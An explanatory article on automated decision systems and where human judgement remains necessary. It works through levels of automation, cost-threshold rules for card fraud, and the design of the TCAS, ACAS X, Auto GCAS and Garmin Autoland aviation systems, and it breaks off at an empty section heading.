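# Automated decision support outside military settings: where human judgement remains necessary

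## What does an automated decision system take over from a person?

An automated decision system is software that makes all or part of a decision about a particular case, such as whether to approve a card payment, lend to an applicant, call a patient back for a second scan or tell a pilot to climb. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The definition refers to functions rather than whole jobs, and deciding involves several functions, so a machine can take over one of them while a person keeps the rest.

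Decision support software gives a person a score, warning or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. An automated decision takes effect without a person having made or approved it. The same program can do either. A fraud model that lists suspicious payments for a bank's investigators is decision support. If the bank connects the same model, unchanged, to the payment network so that a high score blocks the card, the model produces automated decisions.

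### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Suppose a bank's customer tries to buy a television in a town where she has never used her card. A person or a system has to gather the facts (the amount, the shop, the hour, her past spending). The next step is to estimate from those facts the chance that the payment is fraudulent, say 20%. The bank then has to choose whether to approve or refuse the payment, and finally send its decision to the shop's terminal.

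A bank could automate any of these four stages without the others. Software might collect the records for a clerk to interpret, as in much ordinary office computing. The bank could add a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome, and still let the clerk choose. It could also automate the later stages but not the earlier ones. For example, an investigator might form a suspicion by reading the file herself, and a fixed rule would then freeze every account with an open suspicion. In practice, a shop's terminal needs an answer within seconds, so all four stages usually run without anyone involved, and a person steps in when an angry customer calls.

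Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to read transactions and now reads scores has a different job and can make different mistakes.

An older and better-known scheme, from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), ranks automation on a single scale of ten levels. That work reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, but the scale is now used well beyond that field. In the version most people now cite, the person does everything at level one. Over the next three levels, the computer offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead. From level seven upwards, it acts first, and the levels differ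 mainly in whether the person is told.

The step from level five to level six deserves the most attention because it reverses what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a clerk is distracted, the payment is held up at level five but goes through at level six.

As a general theory, the ladder is limited because it has only one dimension. Every gain for the machine has to appear as a loss of control for the person, even though a clerk whose software fetches records in a second may well have more control than before. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. The levels work best as shorthand for who chooses and who acts, and they leave out most of what happens in the first two stages.

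### In, on and out of the loop

Laws, company policies and newspapers mostly use a coarser set of three terms. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its decisions or watching to intervene. In *The End of the Loop*, an argument about American military AI, DiNapoli (2026) makes much the same distinction between direct involvement, oversight of an otherwise automated process, and absence. At the bank, the clerk who releases each payment is in the loop, and a supervisor who watches a screen of refusals and can reverse them is on it. Either of them overrides the system when they depart from its recommendation or stop its action.

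People now use the phrase "human in the loop" to promise human control, but it first described a part of a control system that designers hoped to simplify and, where feasible, replace. The earliest clear printed use that Anderson and Fort (2022) found for *Human Where?* was in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The loop was the kind that keeps a weapon pointed at a moving target, in which an instrument measures the error, something corrects it, and the instrument measures again. The human operator was one component of that loop. Engineers liked the operator's ability to make up for a poor design, but disliked how the same adaptability made the operator hard to describe with equations. Birmingham and Taylor, whose 1954 paper shaped the field, thought the operator's task should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Monitoring for safety was a separate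 role.

The term "human in the loop" has since been used in several senses. Anderson and Fort found authors using it for people who train an algorithm, people whom a simulation trains, and anyone involved with a computer in any way. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. This is weaker than requiring approval, since a person can have the capability and never use it. The group used "human on the loop" for the capability to intervene in a system's design and monitor its operation, and "human in command" for the power to decide when and how to use the system. Two officials can therefore agree that a benefits system needs a human in the loop but mean quite different roles.

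Even a strict definition leaves open how much the person contributes. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate three degrees of involvement and illustrate them with a route planner:

- In "trivial monitoring" the program presents one route and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In "endpoint action" it presents several, labelled fastest or most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks.
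- In "involved interaction" the driver enters only that she wants to visit her sibling, and the program asks when she is travelling, with whom and what she needs to bring. It may end up suggesting the train, or a day nearer the sibling's birthday.

Working back and forth with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) takes this last form. Under this classification, a clerk who can only accept or reject one finished recommendation is a trivial monitor, even though no payment goes out without her approval and she is "in the loop" in the usual sense.

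Chiodo and colleagues favour arrangements that involve a person more often, because the person then has more chances to supply values and notice errors. They accept that each extra human input makes the outcome harder to predict. Their case rests on a formal model, borrowed from the theory of computation, that treats the person as a source the machine can consult. The model establishes how much influence a person could have, but experiments are needed to show whether people use that influence well. One known difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite such evidence.

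### Prediction and judgement

The four stages show where a machine can enter a decision, but not what kind of knowledge the decision needs. The distinction economists draw between prediction and judgement is more useful for that. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. It defines judgement narrowly, as finding out how good or bad each action would be in each possible state of the world.

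Agrawal and colleagues use card fraud as an example. A bank that knew for certain whether a payment was legitimate would know whether to approve it. When the bank is uncertain, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief, and the transaction data contain neither figure. In a medical example, Agrawal and colleagues imagine software reporting that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to weigh the consequences for the patient of doing a biopsy or doing nothing in each case.

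They assumed that only people could do this part, because AI could infer the payoffs a person has in mind only in rudimentary experiments. That assumption is now dated, since developers routinely train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which amounts to estimating human preferences from data. But people still have to provide the ratings, and predicting what raters prefer does not settle whether they were the right people to ask.

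The economists' definition leaves out a second kind of judgement, which is deciding whether the model fits the case at all. If the woman buying the television moved house last week and the bank's data do not include the move, the 20% is a fair estimate for people whose records look like hers but a poor one for her. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) explain the general problem in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, a study of how designers divide work between people and machines. A designer who fixes a procedure in advance knows little about the particular situation in which it will run. Leaving a step to a person postpones it until more facts are available.

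### The threshold rule

Simple algebra shows how much prediction and judgement can differ. Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Blocking a legitimate payment (a false alarm) costs F, and letting a fraudulent one through (a miss) costs M. Correct decisions cost nothing.

If the bank blocks, it loses F whenever the payment was honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it approves, its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, and rearranging gives the rule:

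**Block when p > F / (F + M).**

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so F = 1 and M = 9. The threshold is then 10%, so the bank should block any transaction with a higher chance of fraud than that. If the two errors are equally bad, F = M and the threshold is 50%.

The television purchase has an estimated 20% chance of being fraudulent. Under the first set of costs, blocking it has an expected cost of 0.8 and approving it 1.8, so the bank should block it. Under the second, with both costs at 1, blocking still has an expected cost of 0.8 but approving only 0.2, so the bank should approve it. Both decisions use the same prediction, and neither involves a factual mistake. A more accurate model would resolve the disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 10% or above 50%.

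It therefore matters who sets F and M. The customer bears the embarrassment at the till, while the bank often bears the fraud loss, so a bank that counts only its own losses will choose a lower threshold than its customers would.

The same arithmetic shows when a human reviewer might be worthwhile. Suppose the bank can also have an investigator check the payment at a cost of 0.5, and that the investigator always finds the truth. With F = 1 and M = 9, checking is better than approving when p is above about 5.6%, and better than blocking when p is below 50%. Outside that range, the check costs more than it saves. The range narrows, and can disappear, if the investigator is often wrong or simply repeats what the score implied.

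### What "optimal" means

A cost function assigns a number to how bad each outcome and each action is. An optimal policy is a rule that gives the action with the lowest expected cost for every situation in a model. The threshold rule is a very simple optimal policy. It is optimal only in the sense that no other rule does better on average given the model's probabilities and costs. If the probabilities are wrong, or the cost function omits the customer's embarrassment, the policy is still optimal for the model but may be a bad one for the bank to use.

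Kaliardos and Hansman argued that this difficulty runs deep because "best" is rarely definable for a whole system, and designers often need people where no explicit measure of a good decision exists. Choosing the best arrangement for each part also does not guarantee the best whole. They cited operations research, the mathematical study of efficient decisions, whose optimisation methods had early military success but generally did badly when practitioners applied them to social systems. Practitioners responded by making people active elements of the decision again. Kaliardos and Hansman's broader conclusion, that a human is essential in most reasonably complex decision systems, reflects the software of 1999 and is no guide to what machines can do now. Their argument about missing measures has lasted better because it does not depend on how capable the machine is.

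### Four kinds of system

Civilian decision systems come in four broad kinds, and human judgement enters each at a different point.

- **Hand-written rules** state in advance what to do under which conditions, for example to refuse any payment above a set amount from a new device. The judgement is the rule-writer's. Agrawal and colleagues note that AI research in the 1960s and 1970s worked mainly this way, with success in chess and on factory floors and much less in messier settings.
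- **Optimised policies** come out of a calculation: people write down a model and a cost function, and a computer works out the cheapest action for every situation. The newest collision-avoidance systems for airliners are of this kind.
- **Statistical risk scores** come from fitting a formula to past cases. A score is a prediction only, so someone has to choose the threshold, whether or not they think of it as a moral choice.
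- **General-purpose AI models**, such as large language models, can read a file, estimate a risk, recommend a course and, with access to other software, carry it out. They can cover all four stages of a decision for which nobody has ever written a cost function, which makes it hard to find where the weighing of errors took place.

Engineers have long wanted a formula for dividing work between people and machines. Kaliardos and Hansman describe three that designers tried. The first compares people and machines task by task, using lists of what each does better. The second automates whatever it can and leaves people the rest, which tends to be monitoring work that bores them and makes them less aware of what is going on. The third maximises an overall measure of value, but such a measure is often missing. None had much success in practice, so it has to be argued case by case which parts of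 civilian decisions still need a person, and on what evidence.

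## How do the decision systems built for aircraft work?

Aviation has two well-documented systems in which a machine chooses the action. ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, developed for the FAA. When another aircraft comes too close, the version for airliners tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. This is decision support, since the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) makes automated decisions with the pilot on the loop, taking control of a fighter jet when it is about to hit the ground.

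### TCAS and its hand-written rules

Engineers wrote and tuned the logic of ACAS X's predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), by hand over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS II, the version on large airliners, selects a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot.

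TCAS assesses the threat from another aircraft (the intruder) by time rather than distance, dividing the distance between the two aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. An intruder four nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots is 30 seconds away. This figure, called tau, is misleading when two aircraft converge slowly. An intruder only 0.2 nautical miles away and closing at 12 knots has a tau of 60 seconds, but a slight turn could bring it dangerously close much sooner. The designers therefore added "modified tau", which allows for the intruder accelerating towards the aircraft and approximates the time until it reaches the edge of a protective sphere around the aircraft.

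An intruder counts as a threat only if it passes two tests. The range test compares modified tau with a time threshold, which is usually longer at high altitude. It also screens out aircraft that will pass well to one side. The altitude test checks whether the two aircraft are, or soon will be, too close vertically.

TCAS then chooses between up and down. It projects the intruder along a straight line and its own aircraft along two paths, one climbing and one descending. Both paths assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of *g* to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If one direction avoids crossing the intruder's altitude and gives enough separation, TCAS normally selects it, even when crossing would give more. Otherwise it selects the direction with the greater separation, or descent if the two are equal. It then selects the mildest instruction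 that gives enough separation, which may be only "do not climb". It repeats the check throughout the encounter and can strengthen or reverse the advisory.

Kochenderfer and colleagues cite several studies in which TCAS greatly reduced the risk of collision. But they also report that no record remained of why some of its rules existed, and that an attempt to correct one part of the logic had caused unexpected problems in others. Systems that project an aircraft's path as a straight line also need larger safety margins, because real aircraft don't hold a perfectly straight course, and these margins produce more alerts.

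Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports a talk by Michael Castle, an engineer working on the new system for the FAA. Castle said that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts came when the two aircraft were safely and intentionally separated, and that only a small group of people understood the code well enough to change it.

### Describing an encounter as a Markov decision process

ACAS X replaces these rules with an optimised policy. It is based on a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the probabilities of what happens next are known and depend only on the present situation and the action taken.

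Kochenderfer and colleagues demonstrated the method on a deliberately simple problem. Two aircraft approach each other head-on, 20 seconds from passing, and a conflict occurs if they pass within 100 feet vertically. Five numbers describe the situation, or state: the intruder's relative altitude, the seconds until the aircraft pass, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the status of any advisory already given. The system can stay silent, advise a climb or advise a descent.

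The transition probabilities give, for every state and action, the chance of each possible state one second later. In the simple problem, the vertical speeds of both aircraft vary slightly at random. If the system issues an advisory, the aircraft carrying it begins to respond five seconds later. For a working system, engineers can estimate the probabilities from recorded radar data.

Only the present state matters, so the designers include the relevant history in it. A pilot who received an advisory three seconds ago will behave differently from one who received none. The fifth number in the state therefore records which advisory is in force and how long the pilot still needs to respond.

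The cost function assigns 1 to a conflict, λ (lambda) to an alert, and 0 to everything else. TCAS engineers had also wanted few collisions and few needless alerts, but they measured the two separately and traded them off through dozens of thresholds. With λ, the designers have to state as a number how bad an alert is relative to a conflict.

### The backward calculation

The best action now depends on what the system can do later, because it can still give in a second's time an alert that it withholds now. Richard Bellman worked out the mathematics of such problems in the 1950s, and his equation is at the centre of ACAS X:

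**J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]**

- *s* is the present state, and *s′* is a state that could follow one step later.
- *a* is an action, such as advising a climb.
- *c(s, a)* is the cost incurred immediately by taking that action in that state.
- *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that *s′* comes next.
- Σ means adding up the terms that follow for every possible *s′*.
- *J(s)* is the lowest expected total cost from state *s* onwards, assuming the best choice at every later step.

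The bracket is therefore the cost of an action now plus the expected cost of everything after it. "Min over a" means calculating the bracket for each action and keeping the smallest result. The optimal policy is to take the action that gives this result in that state.

Because J appears on both sides of the equation, the computer solves the collision problem by working backward from the moment the aircraft pass each other. At that point no choices remain, so J is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they aren't. For the states one second earlier, the computer already has every J(s′) it needs to find the best action. It uses those results for the states two seconds before the aircraft pass, and so on back to the start of the encounter. Engineers call this dynamic programming.

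### A worked example

In an invented example with two steps, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. Alerting now leaves a 0.1% risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20.

The system could also wait one step. The threat may disappear in that time, perhaps because the intruder levels off, and then there is no penalty. Let q be the probability that the threat persists.

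The calculation starts with the later step. If the threat is still there, an alert leaves a 0.5% risk of collision because the pilot has less time, for an expected cost of 10 + 50 = 60. Never alerting leaves a 20% risk, for an expected cost of 2,000. Alerting has the lower expected cost, so J for that state is 60.

Back at the first step, waiting leads to a state that costs 60 with probability q and otherwise costs nothing, so its expected cost is 60q. Alerting now costs 20. The system should therefore alert now only if 60q is greater than 20, which means q is greater than 1/3.

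Now suppose the designers decide that an alert costs 50 instead of 10, and nothing else changes.

| | Alert costs 10 | Alert costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of alerting now | 20 | 60 |
| Expected cost of waiting, then alerting if the threat persists | 60q | 100q |
| Alert now if q exceeds | 1/3 | 0.6 |

If the threat has an even chance of persisting, the first system alerts immediately and the second waits. As with the card payment, the probabilities are the same, and the systems differ only in the penalty that someone chose.

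Only the ratio of the costs matters, since multiplying them all by a hundred would leave every comparison unchanged. In the example, an alert is first treated as a thousandth as bad as a collision and then as a two-hundredth. Kochenderfer and colleagues arbitrarily used a tenth for the diagrams of their simple problem. Castle's illustration for ACAS X used a hundredth, but compared an alert with a near mid-air collision, which TCAS studies define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

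A ratio of this kind is hard to choose directly. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest computing the policy for several values of λ, counting the conflicts and alerts each produces, and adopting the value that meets the desired level of safety. Safety officials can discuss collision rates more easily than abstract costs, but they still have to decide how many extra alerts a further reduction in risk is worth. Castle pointed out that a system could in theory be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots constantly and far in advance, but nobody would want to fly with it.

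### The lookup table

Nearly all of this calculation happens on the ground, before the system goes into an aircraft. The designers divide each continuous quantity into steps and compute the costs at every combination. For the simple problem, Kochenderfer and colleagues used 21 values for each of the first four state variables and 11 for the fifth, giving about 2.14 million states. A desktop computer could solve this problem within seconds. But a sixth variable with 21 values would raise the total to about 45 million, and each further variable would multiply it again, so designers have a strong reason to use few variables. According to Castle, the ACAS X design of 2014 also used five.

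The result is a large table of costs, which engineers load into the aircraft's electronics. Once a second, ACAS X estimates the current state, looks up the cost of each possible action and selects the one with the lowest cost. In one of Castle's examples, the cost was 0.8 for giving no alert and 0.1 for advising the pilot to level off, so the system advised levelling off. For states between grid points, Kochenderfer and colleagues took a weighted average of the surrounding entries.

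The table also makes the system easier to revise. If air traffic rules change and aircraft start to fly closer together, engineers can alter the model or the weights and recalculate the table, instead of searching through interdependent rules. Some logic is still written by hand. The table doesn't include the aircraft's actual altitude, so a separate rule blocks resolution advisories below a set height.

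### Uncertain sensors and uncertain pilots

The system's sensors are imperfect, so it doesn't know the state exactly, although the calculation so far has assumed that it does. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, modelled the TCAS sensor with a typical error of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in direction. At a range of five nautical miles, a 10-degree error puts the other aircraft nearly a nautical mile to one side of its true position.

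ACAS X keeps a list of possible states with a probability for each, which engineers call a belief state. It updates the probabilities after every new measurement using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. The probability rises for states that would make the measurement likely and falls for the others. The system then averages the penalty for each action over all the states, weighted by probability.

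Averaging over the possible states can change the decision. In an invented example, there is a 70% chance that the intruder will pass safely above, in which case staying silent has an expected penalty of 5. There is a 30% chance that the intruder is lower than it appears, in which case staying silent has a penalty of 100. An alert has a penalty of 20 either way. A system that used only the most likely state would compare 5 with 20 and stay silent. Averaging gives silence a penalty of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.5, so the better choice is to alert.

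The averaging method that Kochenderfer and colleagues adopted simplifies the calculation by treating all uncertainty about the state as if it will vanish at the next step. It therefore assigns no value to the information an action would provide. This does little harm in collision avoidance, because climbing or descending hardly affects what the sensors can measure, but it would be a serious defect in a system for medical diagnosis, where ordering a test may be the best action.

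Pilots' responses are also uncertain, and the way designers model them can change the policy in surprising ways. In the simple problem, the pilot always takes exactly five seconds to respond. The computed policy therefore gave no alert when the aircraft were very close in altitude and only a few seconds from passing, which is when most people would expect a warning. The modelled pilot could not react in time, so an alert would have added a penalty without preventing anything. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted that if the model gave pilots some chance of responding immediately, the policy might recommend alerts right up to the last moment.

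One proposal was to model the pilot's response delay as random instead of fixed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) lists pilots who don't respond at all among the uncertainties that ACAS X represents. The pilot decides whether to follow the system's advice, but the system chooses that advice using probabilities of how the pilot will respond. If real crews respond more slowly or less often than the model predicts, the advice is no longer optimal for them.

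### Simulation, flight tests and proof

Engineers rely on simulation to test collision-avoidance systems because they can't wait for real collisions. Temizer and colleagues, who were designing for unmanned aircraft, built a statistical model of encounters from nine months of US radar data and used it to generate 15,000 encounters. In each one, the system under test controlled one of two aircraft on scripted courses. Systems with precise sensors reduced collision risk with very little deviation from the flight plan. Systems with limited sensors also kept the risk low, but had to manoeuvre somewhat more to make up for what they couldn't detect.

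Castle reported in 2014 that near mid-air collisions in simulation were about 40% to 60% as likely with ACAS X as with TCAS II when ACAS X combined several sources of tracking data. ACAS X also issued 30% to 40% fewer resolution advisories. In 2015, MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25%. The two sets of figures agree reasonably well on safety, but Castle also claimed that ACAS X might be 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near-collisions, which is hard to reconcile with either.

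All these numbers come from the developers or people working with them, and they apply to modelled encounters. Simulation is good at exposing calculation errors but much worse at exposing a mistaken assumption, such as one about how pilots react, if the simulator and the optimiser share it. Flight tests provide a partial check. In 2013 the FAA flew a prototype through more than 120 encounter scenarios, and a year later it tested the unmanned version with an aircraft that responded automatically.

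A system that performs better on average can still do worse in individual cases. Kochenderfer and colleagues show one simulated encounter in which their optimised logic prevented a near-collision that TCAS failed to prevent, and another in which the reverse happened. Engineers reviewing TCAS could trace such a failure to a rule, but the optimised logic is a table with millions of entries, which may make no sense to a reader. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore expected certification to require confidence in the method that generated the table, as well as tests of the result.

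Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than a sample of encounters, to establish that a property holds in every case that satisfies stated assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues applied it to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows a given advisory cannot come too close to the intruder, and checked the proofs with theorem-proving software. They then compared these safe regions with the advisories that a version of the ACAS X table gave.

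In some states, the table gave an advisory that the proof could not certify as safe. Such a conflict isn't necessarily an error, since the system may be able to strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later, and the team extended its analysis to cover later advisories. But the conflicts gave the developers specific cases to examine. The optimiser had minimised an average, in which a rare bad state counts for very little, while the proof covered every state, however rare. The proof still depends on its assumptions about how the two aircraft move and how the pilot responds.

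### Auto GCAS: acting at the last moment

Auto GCAS deals with a simpler threat, because the ground doesn't manoeuvre. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* describes the system, which the company developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system uses the aircraft's precise position, a model of its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*, so the pilot feels five times their normal weight. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

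The system starts the pull-up at the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground. That moment depends on speed and flight path as well as height, so a fixed minimum altitude would not work. A jet in a steep, fast dive needs thousands of feet to recover, while one flying level along a valley may be safe at a few hundred.

The engineers' first requirement for the system was to do no harm, the second was not to impede the pilot, and the third was to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but it ranked last because a violent pull-up at the wrong moment could cause an accident. Fighter pilots also fly low and dive steeply as part of their job, and if the system kept interrupting them, they would have good reason to switch it off and lose its protection.

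Acting late reconciles these requirements, as the worked example shows. Early in a dive, q is low because a conscious pilot will almost certainly pull up without help. By the last possible moment, a pilot who intended to recover would normally have begun, so q is close to 1 and an intervention is rarely unnecessary. In air traffic, waiting one step raised the risk of collision fivefold, but a fighter responds to its controls predictably enough that waiting adds little risk until the last safe moment, provided that the map and the position are accurate.

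The development team had to show that the system could pull up in time over difficult ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an F-16 made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one series of flights totalling 141 hours. The last flight passed over parts of Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

### The accidents and the record

Most of the crashes that motivated Auto GCAS involved working aircraft. A pilot may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented in cloud or focus so closely on a target that he forgets the ground. According to Air Force statistics cited by Lockheed Martin, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. One such crash, in 2001, killed Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer. The commander of George's former squadron later told Air Force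 Reserve Command that an automatic pull-up could have saved them, but their jet did not have the system.

Research on the system took nearly three decades before the Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in September 2014. Two more F-16 pilots died in ground collisions that November and December, one over the Gulf of Mexico and one while approaching a base in the Middle East. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system saved two pilots within four months of being introduced.

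Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two incidents in 2020 in which Auto GCAS took over an F-16 after its pilot lost consciousness. In January, a pilot passed out at 15,800 feet, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July, another passed out at 17,000 feet, and it took over at about 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that their own actions would have come too late. The center recorded eight losses of consciousness across several types of aircraft that fiscal year, and only these two led to an automatic recovery.

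Sources differ slightly on how many pilots and aircraft the system has saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli subsidiary repeated that figure in December 2026 when she announced a contract to fit Israel's F-16s with the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force's figure is more official, but its page probably has yet to include one save.

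Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* gives an early projection that the system would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. Both counts already exceed the projection for people but are still short of the one for aircraft. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is fairly secure if the pilot was unconscious but less so if the pilot was merely distracted. The totals also leave out unnecessary pull-ups, so they measure the system's benefit but not all of its drawbacks.

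The US military evidently considers the balance favourable. F-35s began receiving the system in 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes how the F-16 version is being expanded and upgraded. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

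### Why engineers could solve these problems

Both systems began with the goal of avoiding a collision, which hardly anyone disputes. The people in both aircraft want this, and so do the airlines, the regulator and the people on the ground. They could disagree about how much a needless alert or an unwanted pull-up mattered, but they agreed that a collision was the disaster to prevent. A bank and the customer whose card it blocks don't share a goal to the same extent.

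The physics was also well known. An aircraft can only climb so fast or turn so tightly, and a few numbers can describe most of what matters over the next 20 seconds. Intruders and pilots are less predictable, but radar records contain many examples of how aircraft behave. Each encounter ends quickly with a clear result, so engineers can tell whether an action worked. A lender, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

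Aircraft emergencies leave little time, which weakens the case for asking a person before acting. An unconscious pilot can't approve a pull-up, and even an alert one may take five seconds to start a climb. TCAS and ACAS X still leave the manoeuvre to the airline pilot, who may know something the sensors have missed but has no time to consult anyone else. Many other civilian decisions allow hours or weeks, so the need for speed alone can't justify leaving people out of them.

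Finally, the engineers could test the system in simulation, where they could repeat an encounter many times, change one assumption, and study thousands of collisions without putting anyone at risk. These tests were informative because the simulator used the same physics that governs real aircraft. A simulated court or welfare office would need a model of how people respond to being judged, and nobody has one nearly as reliable as the equations for a climbing aircraft.

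## How far has automated decision-making gone in civilian flying?

Civil aviation regulators have approved software that tells airline pilots how to avoid a collision, and a system that can land a small aircraft when its pilot can't. So far, they have not let automation replace either of the two pilots in an airliner.

### ACAS X has approval but few users

US and European standards bodies finished the technical standard for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, in September 2018, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted it in November 2022, according to Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. The European Union (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or version 7.1 of the older TCAS II logic if they weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers. FlightGlobal calls this the first major change to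 Europe's collision-avoidance rules since 2015.

Few airlines, if any, have taken up the option. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, reported that the agency's standard for ACAS Xa equipment had been in force since February 2020 but nobody had applied for certification under it. The Air Current reported in 2026 that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version for fixed-wing aircraft. Bianco claims that the system has been working on airliners for years, but he probably treats approval of the standard, which only sets requirements for manufacturers' equipment, as approval of a product.

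TCAS works well, which is probably one reason for the delay. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, the risk of mid-air collision has fallen by 90%, partly because of TCAS. An airline that already complies with the law has little commercial reason to pay for a replacement.

A fatal collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025 increased the pressure to upgrade. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it does not issue them at low altitude. The helicopter had no integrated traffic-alerting system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, recommended for the first time that the FAA require ACAS X. An NTSB (2026) presentation described simulations in which the helicopter carried ACAS Xr,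 an unfinished version for rotorcraft. The risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than half, even with the jet's altitude limits unchanged.

Congress has moved first on a simpler technology, ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. It gives the pilot more information but doesn't choose a manoeuvre. Noëth (2026), in *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*, reports a deal in principle to require it. NTSB staff had warned that the detailed requirements in one bill might delay ACAS Xa. They also noted that the bill's helicopter provision did not cover military aircraft, although the helicopter in the Washington collision was military.

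In guidance quoted by Maggard, the FAA treats the collision avoidance system TCAS II as a supplement to the pilot, who is primarily responsible for avoiding a collision. Air traffic controllers give up more authority than pilots do, since ICAO accepts in its manual that pilots will sometimes follow the system against a controller's instructions.

Pilots also need to know when the system has stopped working. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and a smaller jet collided head-on over Brazil after the smaller jet's crew did not notice that their transponder and TCAS were off. Neither crew received a warning. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa now classes a missing instruction as a hazardous failure.

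### Garmin Autoland decides where to land

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over far more of the pilot's job. According to Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, a passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if it detects that the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. It then selects a suitable airport, calculates a route that allows for terrain and bad weather, communicates with air traffic control, flies the approach and lands.

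Autoland carries out all four stages of the decision, from gathering information to acting on it. The nearest runway may be short or have a thunderstorm over it, so engineers have to decide in advance how much farther Autoland should fly to reach a better one.

The threshold rule explains why the system can reasonably start on incomplete evidence. An unnecessary activation causes alarm and perhaps a diversion, but a pilot who is well can take back control. If the pilot has collapsed and nobody else aboard can fly, failing to start would probably kill everyone.

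Autoland was first certified in May 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. By October 2026, Garmin counted more than 2,500 equipped aircraft across more than 15 models, including nearly 250 that were retrofitted. Autoland was first certified for twin-engine jets in 2026, on the HondaJet Elite II and Embraer Phenom 300EV. All of these are small aircraft, and many can legally fly with one pilot, so there may be nobody else to take over.

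### The landing in Colorado

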